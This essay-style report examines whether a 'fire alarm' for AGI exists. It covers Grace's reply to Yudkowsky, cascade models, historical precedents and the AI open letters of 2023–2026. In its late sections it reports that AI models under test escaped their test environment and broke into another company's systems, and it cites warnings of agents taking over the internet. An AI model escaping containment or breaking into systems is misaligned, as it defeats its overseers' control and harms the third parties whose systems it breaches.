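Grace started her 2021 reply to Yudkowsky with the unreliability of fire alarms. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, grew nervous, and then moved quickly once someone in a fire warden's vest told them to leave. She also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. All ten people who died had been in the restaurant, and by some accounts customers there had wanted to finish or pay for their meals. Grace wasn't sure how well the evidence supports that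 explanation.

She then argued that alarms seldom work by creating common knowledge. Most alarms go off without a fire, so they can't make it common knowledge that there is one. They also seldom make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because people know that others sometimes stay put and scoff. Someone who hears an alarm therefore can't be certain that everyone approves of leaving, let alone that everyone knows that everyone approves.

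Grace thought that alarms mainly help by alerting people who have not noticed the fire, especially people who are asleep. They also let a cautious person justify leaving without citing her own fear. Colleges and offices usually require everyone to leave when an alarm sounds, so a person who walks out is following a rule and doesn't reveal how frightened she is. The noise is also so unpleasant that even people who aren't afraid want to get away from it.

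All of these can happen by degrees, and Grace's main disagreement with Yudkowsky follows from this. A worried person is better off if just one colleague agrees with her, or if she can cite a surprising new system such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Grace thought that groups usually deal with danger through "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", and through some brave people who risk embarrassment by speaking early. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, a third goes to look, and the group's worry grows or fades.

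Her historical examples were brief, and she admitted that she knew some of them only slightly. For the ozone layer, the closest thing to an alarm she found was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which supported the theory that certain industrial gases were destroying ozone. National bans followed, but the Academy was responding to scientists who were already worried. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which the whole world heard about, did not produce an immediate and obvious response. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

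Grace also doubted that fear of looking scared is what holds people back. She would find it just as hard to leave a room of people filling in forms if she saw hundred-dollar bills falling past the window, even though leaving for that reason wouldn't make her look timid. People may dislike standing out, or feel that leaving a group amounts to claiming the right to lead it. She also suggested that groups may judge risks well and lone individuals may overreact, since there was no fire at Columbia. Once a few people have taken up a cause, they can offer approval to others who join, so joining may take no courage. Overall, she still guessed that social pressure makes people somewhat less cautious than they should be.

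So Grace advised readers not to treat the absence of a future alarm as reason enough to start working on AI safety. She suggested they instead ask whether embarrassment was distorting their judgement, and correct for it. Groups could make concern easier to voice by discussing it in pairs before a large meeting, or by giving someone the authority to stop a project. She added that people could build an alarm for AI, as they do for fires. They would have to choose a measurement, agree beforehand on what precaution a given result should trigger, and have a respected body publish the results.

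Grace said she was agnostic about whether an alarm would come, so she did not dispute the strict reading of Yudkowsky's forecast. Her reply counts against the broad reading, because it gives reason to doubt that nothing would change without an alarm.

### COVID-19, Challenger and Chernobyl

One reader objected that the process Grace described, in which people respond to danger through evidence and discussion, often fails. The reader cited COVID-19, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl disaster as examples. The reader agreed that natural alarms are rare, but thought this was the problem. Ways of creating common knowledge take effort to set up, the reader argued, so we shouldn't expect one to exist unless someone has built it.

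Grace wrote in her essay that the ordinary process did not look obviously up to the challenge. In a note, she said she suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late.

The three disasters also had different causes. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued that the cold might cause rubber seals to fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. The engineers lacked the power to stop the launch, but embarrassment had not silenced them. At Chernobyl, later the same year, the problem was secrecy. A test at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power of this type of reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know this.

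COVID-19 had something very like a purpose-built alarm. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert at the time, on 30 January 2020. Italy did not lock down nationwide until 9 March, and Britain not until 23 March. Governments had all heard the declaration and knew that the others had heard it, but they had not agreed in advance on what to do next.

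These cases justify doubts about relying on discussion to deal with danger. They give less support to the idea that a lack of common knowledge caused the failures. They also leave out dangers that people dealt with in time. For example, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

### How silence can break without an alarm

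Grace suggested that each person who leaves a smoky building makes it less embarrassing for the next person to leave. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a mathematical model of such a process in 1978, using riots as his main example. In his model everyone has a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 will join once five others have.

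Suppose each person in a group of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 acts first, followed by the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, only the first person acts, because everyone else needs at least two others to act first.

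Let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or less. If *r* people have acted so far, *F*(*r*) will have acted after the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2 and so on up to *F*(99) = 100. In the second, *F*(0) = 1 and *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has acted. The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by 0.01.

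The result also holds when the thresholds are less neatly spaced. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone does if it is 13. An observer who sees four protesters cannot tell whether the other 96 are content or a small change away from joining in.

In the model, a group can start to act without an alarm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, which would cut everyone's threshold to almost nothing at once. One more person who is willing to go second may be enough, which makes Grace's remark about brave people more exact. The actor who walked out of the room at Brown played this part. The model simplifies by counting everyone equally, but in practice a famous scientist may move more people than a student does.

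The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to political opinion from the late 1980s onwards. He distinguished what people privately want from what they say they want, and called the gap preference falsification. A person who dislikes a government may praise it in public because dissent is risky. As more people dissent, the risk to each of them falls, and people who had kept quiet begin to speak. The result is a preference cascade, in which many people quickly voice a view they already held. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including dissidents. In a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

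Cascades fit one part of Yudkowsky's argument. They depend on thresholds that nobody can see, so no one in 2017 could have named the event that would start one. But he also expected people to stay quiet until AGI was nearly built, whereas a cascade can begin at any time, even without new evidence. The run of public warnings from AI company staff in 2026 looks like a cascade, although people changing their minds because of new evidence would produce much the same pattern.

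A cascade brings out concern that people already have, but it will not move someone who sincerely thinks the concern is mistaken. If ten of the 100 people in Granovetter's crowd would never act, the other 90 could all join in and there would still be no sign "that everyone knows and agrees on".

### What the inventors expected

Yudkowsky's story about Wilbur Wright is accurate. In a speech in France in November 1908, Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur had made the remark after a bad summer of tests, when their glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes, and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. By the end of 1902 they could steer a glider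 reliably and were designing an engine. Wilbur's 1901 estimate was off by nearly half a century, but for at least a year before the flight he knew that powered flight was close, when almost no one else did.

The evidence about Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first nuclear reactor, needs more care. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each splitting atom split further atoms. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's memories of early 1939, just after physicists in America had learned that uranium atoms could split. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that they may die of it.

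At that point nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. By March, Szilard and Fermi had each taken part in experiments suggesting that it released about two per atom, and Fermi began working towards a reactor, which first ran in December 1942. Fermi therefore held his doubts for a few weeks and gave them up when he saw the evidence. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admitted that he had not kept the source, so this second remark is weak evidence.

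In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and, by his own account, thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, which used far more energy than they released. He may also have been less dismissive in private. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had quietly advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject because it might one day matter for defence. If so, his public statement did not fully reflect his own opinion.

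All these stories are about experts who thought a technology was further away than it was, but there are plenty of opposite cases. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Physicists have repeatedly expected fusion power stations within a few decades. So the stories support Yudkowsky's claim that a technology can feel distant to an expert and arrive soon, but they don't show how often that happens. In both of his own cases, the inventors learned that success was near well before they achieved it, while outsiders got no warning.

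### The letter of 1939

In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two other Hungarian-born physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, decided to warn the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb. They asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter, dated 2 August, said that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium seemed almost certain to be possible soon and might lead to extremely powerful bombs. No one had yet built a reactor or a bomb.

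The physicists had no fire alarm because their colleagues disagreed about whether an atomic bomb was practical. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected nuclear physicist alive, thought that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would take the industrial effort of an entire country. Szilard acted while the bomb was only a possibility, and used Einstein's fame to make the White House take it seriously.

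Roosevelt heard the letter's contents on 11 October 1939, agreed that they called for action, and set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for materials. The project grew large only after a group of British scientists concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was practical and could be ready in time for the war. Although the president had accepted the warning almost immediately, a serious response took two years.

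Szilard had tried a different kind of warning in February of that year, when he asked physicists in several countries to keep their results on neutrons secret so that Germany could not use them. Fermi reluctantly agreed. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused and published his results. Secrecy required everyone to take part, so the Americans then saw no point in holding back. American journals began to withhold papers on fission in 1940, when the war was under way.

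The August letter required much less cooperation, since one government could act on it alone. It also called for more research, and the United States eventually responded to a warning about atomic bombs by building them. Experts who warn a government that a technology could be decisive may prompt it to speed up development. With AI, the same evidence may persuade some officials to slow development down and others to try to develop it first.

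### The moratorium of 1974

In the 1970s, biologists asked for restraint in using a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues complied. The result of the technique was called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. More biologists raised the issue at a conference in 1973 and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

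In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, and Berg's group said the hazard was only potential. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as the risk of an experiment rose. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines in 1976.

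This is close to what Grace described, and she listed it among her examples. Concern spread from a few people, and some scientists opposed restrictions to the end. James Watson, who had signed the letter, argued at Asilomar for lifting the moratorium. The biologists never agreed on how dangerous the work was, but they only had to agree to delay some of it while they found out.

Restraint was easier here than in most cases, for several reasons. The letter listed particular experiments, so biologists could tell whether a planned one was covered. Few laboratories had the skills to do them. Several signers were leaders in the new methods, so they would share the delay they were asking others to accept. The wait lasted some months, and researchers could carry on with other work in the meantime. Most of them depended on public grants and made their names by publishing, so anyone who broke the moratorium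 would have had trouble funding the work and taking credit for it. There was also hardly any industry yet. Genentech, the first well-known company built on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976.

The letter also made the request common knowledge among molecular biologists. Every one of them read *Science* or heard about the letter, and knew that rivals had too. In this sense the signers built an alarm for their field without waiting for an accident or a discovery. The moratorium does not contradict Yudkowsky's strict prediction, because his essay is about a sign that would come from progress in AI itself, but it does show that experts can coordinate on an uncertain danger before any harm occurs.

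How well the 1974 request to biologists serves as a precedent for AI depends on which activity people want to stop. A request to leave out one hazardous kind of training data, or to avoid one type of experiment, could resemble it. The pause letter of 2023 asked for something harder, because it covered the main product of companies that were competing for customers and investment. Developers cannot easily predict how capable a new model will be, and companies can train models without public grants or publishing their methods. The biologists also had a good idea of how to settle their question, by testing whether weakened bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. Over the following years they found the risks smaller than they had feared and relaxed the rules. AI researchers do not agree on any test that would show when it was safe to resume.

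## What the experts' public statements said and who signed them

An open letter can make worry about AI common knowledge among researchers, as Berg's 1974 letter did for his request to molecular biologists. To be the fire alarm that Yudkowsky ruled out, a statement on AI would have to show nearly all respected researchers openly treating AGI as close. The 2023 statements fell short because some respected people refused to sign them and those who signed meant different things by them.

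### The pause letter

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. Bengio, a computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks.

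"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared rules to ensure that new systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of products already on sale could continue. "More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed definition, so the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, suggested applying the pause above some threshold of computation used in training. The institute admitted that working out the rules would take longer than six months.

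The letter doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive. It says AI is becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and asks whether people should build minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It is much more definite about when to act. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the letter responds, "That point is now."

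This comes close to the message of a fire alarm, but the institute acknowledged that researchers disagreed about the reason for it. In its answers to questions a few days later, it assumed AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected". It told readers who thought AGI was hype that their view was fine, since even scientists who work on AI every day disagree about the issue.

The signers included Bengio, Russell, Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company. Within days the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The institute believed that these three companies would like a pause and were continuing only because their rivals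 were. When the letter came out, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented.

The total number of signers is uncertain. The letter's page shows 31,810, but a paper published in June 2023 gives more than 50,000. Someone shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Later checks for false names may explain the lower figure.

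Some people who did not sign the letter were at least as worried as the signers. Hinton still worked at Google, and he later told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise the company publicly until he had left. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that many researchers feared a disaster but were more willing to admit it privately than openly. If he was right, AI researchers in March 2023 were still in much the same position as the students in the smoky room.

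### What the signers wanted

That spring Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signer from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They warned that the sample was very small and biased, and the quarter or so who replied may have differed from the rest. But the Future of Life Institute had approached many of these early signers personally before the letter was published, so the sample came from the experts whose names gave the letter its credibility.

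Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several thought a pause was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

The signatories signed the letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to reach regulators, and others wanted the public to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Grace had described fire alarms similarly, as giving cautious people an excuse to leave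 without admitting fear.

Most of their worries were about AI systems that already existed or soon would. They talked about convincing falsehoods, political manipulation, better phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, users growing attached to chatbots, and job losses. Winfield and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought companies were ignoring ordinary engineering practice. Barto said an engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it.

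A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Vardi told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us." A few disagreed. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about existential risk, and the South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman thought there might be only one chance to get some things right.

The letter made it common knowledge that many experts thought AI development was going too fast. It did not make it common knowledge that many experts thought AGI was near, because many signers did not believe this or did not have it in mind. The interviews are also some evidence against the idea that fear of embarrassment keeps experts quiet, since the signers interviewed put their names to a prominent letter even though they disagreed with much of it.

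### The extinction statement

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that avoided most of these disagreements. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bill Gates, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Executives from Microsoft and professors from Chinese universities also signed. *The New York Times* counted more than 350 signers when the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false names. The center also noted that leaders from Meta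 had not signed.

The sentence gives no date for AGI or probability of extinction, and it recommends no policy. A researcher who saw a 1 percent chance of disaster in the next hundred years could sign it, and so could one who expected disaster by 2030. A signer could favour a ban on new models or oppose all regulation. The statement therefore has no value as a forecast that AGI is close, so it can't be the sign that Yudkowsky said would never come.

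The extinction statement made concern about extinction more respectable. In 2017 a researcher who brought up human extinction might have looked foolish to colleagues, but after May 2023 the same researcher could point out that the three chief executives and two of the world's most cited computer scientists had signed the statement. Yudkowsky thought the purpose of an alarm was to make it safe to act, and the statement partly served that purpose by making extinction easier to talk about. It did not make it easier to claim that the time left was short.

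At least one signer, the well-known computer security expert Bruce Schneier, regretted signing almost immediately. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a post of 1 June 2023, he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered serious but no reason to panic. He was surprised when newspapers reported a warning of extinction, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

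Nobody has interviewed the signers of the extinction statement as Struckman and Kupiec interviewed those of the pause letter, so it is hard to say how many shared his reading. His case does show a weakness in using a joint statement to create common knowledge. Everyone can see who signed, and everyone knows that others can see it, but readers can't tell from the names how each person understood the sentence.

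### Hinton and Bengio change their estimates

Individual researchers were more specific about timing. In 2015 Hinton told *The New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Two days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

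One of Hinton's reasons came from comparing computers with brains. A person has to teach others slowly, in words, while many copies of one AI model can each learn from different material and share the results directly, so that every copy has what any of them learned. Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers work more like brains, but he came to suspect that digital systems might already learn better.

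Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive. They had once thought it was "decades or even centuries away", but now thought it might come "within a few years or decades". He said the shorter end of this range, about five years, worried him most because it left so little time to prepare.

These changes count against Yudkowsky's prediction that people who say "later" will keep saying it after each advance. Hinton had thought human-level AI was more than half a century away, then shortened his estimate by decades. Bengio changed both his expectations and what he worked on. They are only two researchers, but both were among the most respected in their field, and in Yudkowsky's scenario such changes would come only shortly before AGI.

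Neither man was confident about the new date, though. Hinton's range runs from 2028 to 2043, and Bengio's is wider. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he might be completely wrong about digital intelligence overtaking humans, and that people should worry now because nobody really knew. Yudkowsky had predicted that the uncertainty would last and argued that people should start work despite it.

### The researchers who disagreed

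LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and had access to much the same evidence, but he reached the opposite conclusion. On the day the extinction statement appeared, he wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He added that until researchers had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog, "discussing how to make it safe is premature". A few weeks later he told reporters that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous".

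LeCun tied safety research to a milestone, dog-level AI, that he thought was still far away. The 2017 essay was a reply to this argument. LeCun was not simply hostile to the subject. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that he had agreed to the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from the 2017 conference where Yudkowsky probably put his question to the panel.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how machines and people form concepts, objected to the evidence in the pause letter. *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (Mitchell, 2023) traced the letter's claim about human-competitive AI to a paper on GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had neither the version of GPT-4 tested nor its training data. She thought the results would be hard to interpret even if they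 held up.

Mitchell agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for more accurate and transparent systems, but did not sign because she did not want to add to the hype. She thought the phrase "powerful digital minds" would mislead the public. That same week, US senator Chris Murphy had tweeted that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, and Mitchell had replied that every sentence of his description was incorrect. In her essay she explained that ChatGPT's training data contained plenty of text about chemistry and that nothing inside it decides to do anything. Murphy accused his critics of bullying politicians out of regulating technology, although Mitchell wanted more regulation too.

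Her objection bears directly on Yudkowsky's first prediction, that evidence of AGI would remain open to dispute. GPT-4 was the strongest evidence behind the letter, and a respected scientist disputed it within days, for reasons a careful reader could accept.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the extinction statement on the day it came out. They accepted that progress in 2023 might have raised the chance of an AI wiping out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. If the executives thought such a system was still a scientific breakthrough away, harms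 already under way should come first.

Lazar and his co-authors suspected that most signers held the second view. They thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously would do serious damage long before any AI acted on its own. They were also wary of company heads who asked for rules that might strengthen their own position, and compared them to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as firefighters.

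The dilemma works best against someone who thinks preparation can be quick. Yudkowsky would have rejected its second half, since he believed that safety research might take decades and that nobody would know when only a few years remained. On that view, a problem can be urgent even if the danger is distant. But the dilemma shows how little the statement committed its signers to. Schneier, who had signed it, quoted the passage saying that runaway AI was some way off and agreed with it.

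Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argued in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that people exaggerate the split between researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about future catastrophe. Both groups distrust technology companies to regulate themselves, and they support many of the same laws. Bristow and colleagues thought the groups differ mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control. Readers of the two 2023 statements could therefore see wide agreement that AI needed oversight and open disagreement about whether anything like AGI was coming.

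### Did the heads of research groups dismiss the danger?

Yudkowsky's third prediction was that heads of major research groups would still dismiss the fear of extinction when only the last piece of AGI was missing. In 2023 most of the best-known heads publicly took that fear seriously. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now leads Microsoft's AI division. Bengio signed both statements while he was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec institute that announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

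LeCun fits the prediction well, and Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. With one prominent holdout at a large company, the prediction is not plainly false, but by mid-2023 such dismissal was unusual among the field's leading figures. Meta's position has since become less clear. LeCun has left to start his own company, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

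In 2023, most of the people who wanted to put present problems such as biased software first were critics of the large companies, not the research heads Yudkowsky had expected to make that case. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of language models, came from researchers whose reply to the pause letter Mitchell quoted. They thought talk of powerful digital minds led people to hold the software responsible instead of the companies that built it. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data.

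Some of the executives may not have meant what they signed. Mitchell mentioned the argument that public fear of AI helps companies sell it, because people who fear a product also believe that it is powerful. But the prediction was about what the heads of research groups would say in public, so insincerity would not make it correct. Its best remaining defence is that nobody knows whether only the last piece is missing, and if AGI is still decades away, these people or their successors have time to change their minds again.

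### A ban and a request for brakes

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than a six-month pause, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly backed it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed. So did Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, whom The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* listed among the early signers. The heads of the three leading companies did not sign. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times its figure for the pause letter.

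That month, a commenter in an online discussion had expected fewer than 50 employees of AI laboratories to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped. Nine months later, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made a milder request. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduced the full text. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

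The letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems.

A first-day copy of the signer list has 1,134 names or placeholders, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had risen to 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Altman and Hassabis were not among the prominent names at the top of the first-day list, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The same week, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman had talked about a "need" to slow AI.

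Mowshowitz quoted a rough count that compared the signatures with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, as had 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that the share among senior researchers was much higher. The low percentages are little evidence of what the other employees thought, because they had had only a day to sign and many of them do not work on AI research.

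The 267 anonymous signers are more informative. They made up nearly a quarter of the first day's total, even though the letter was cautious and their chief scientists or chief executives had signed it by name. Some may have feared trouble with managers or attention from strangers rather than looking foolish, but fewer would have hidden their names if supporting the letter had felt completely safe.

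Seventy signers left comments, which show that people with very different views could accept the wording. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could foresee unless a slowdown was negotiated soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Only some of the seventy said they wanted a slowdown now, so the comments do not show that the October 2025 commenter was wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

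The signers were bolder about timing than those of 2023. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four, while many politicians still suspected that claims about its abilities were marketing. If that is accurate, something close to common knowledge may exist inside some laboratories but not outside them. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the letter would spread that common knowledge. He thought coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, in China as well as the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

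Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its opening, which says that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have preferred stronger wording but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers.

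The four statements fit that explanation fairly well.

| Statement | When AGI will arrive | Danger | Request | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No date | "Profound risks" | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No date | Extinction, named beside pandemics and nuclear war | Make it a priority | All three signed |
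| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No date | Implied by the request | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met | None signed |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No date, but automated AI research may be close | "Real risk" of losing control | Build tools for a later slowdown | Amodei signed |

Company heads signed the statements that did not require them to change what they were doing. Four statements are too few to prove a rule, and the executives may have had good reasons to think that a pause or a ban would fail. But the pattern makes the growing lists of names weak evidence of growing agreement on what to do. According to Willison, Microsoft also organised a letter that summer, dated 24 July, in which 235 companies defended AI models that anyone can download and argued that concentrating AI in a few closed models adds to the risk. OpenAI signed it later.

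### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the employees' letter while he was at Anthropic, then resigned six weeks later with a much harsher message. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. In an interview with Mills (2026), in Axios' *Scoop*, he blamed competition, saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

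People who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", and an alignment lead at the company put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10 percent. The extinction statement, by contrast, had given no probability or timeframe.

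One person had spoken out at great personal sacrifice, and others then said things that would have been harder to say the week before. This resembles a preference cascade, although the summer's events may simply have made the others more worried.

Amodei then wrote that he agreed with most of what Coxon had said, but he also set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI. On 12 September he said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Paddo concluded that Coxon and his former chief executive had disagreed only about what to do, never about the facts.

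People outside the companies still disputed the facts. ABC News said the new warnings had revived a debate over AI escaping human control, which it traced to Alan Turing in 1951. Some observers played down the summer's break-ins by AI models, pointing out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The clearest evidence available could still have an ordinary explanation, as was the case with GPT-4 in 2023.

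## What surveys of researchers and the public show

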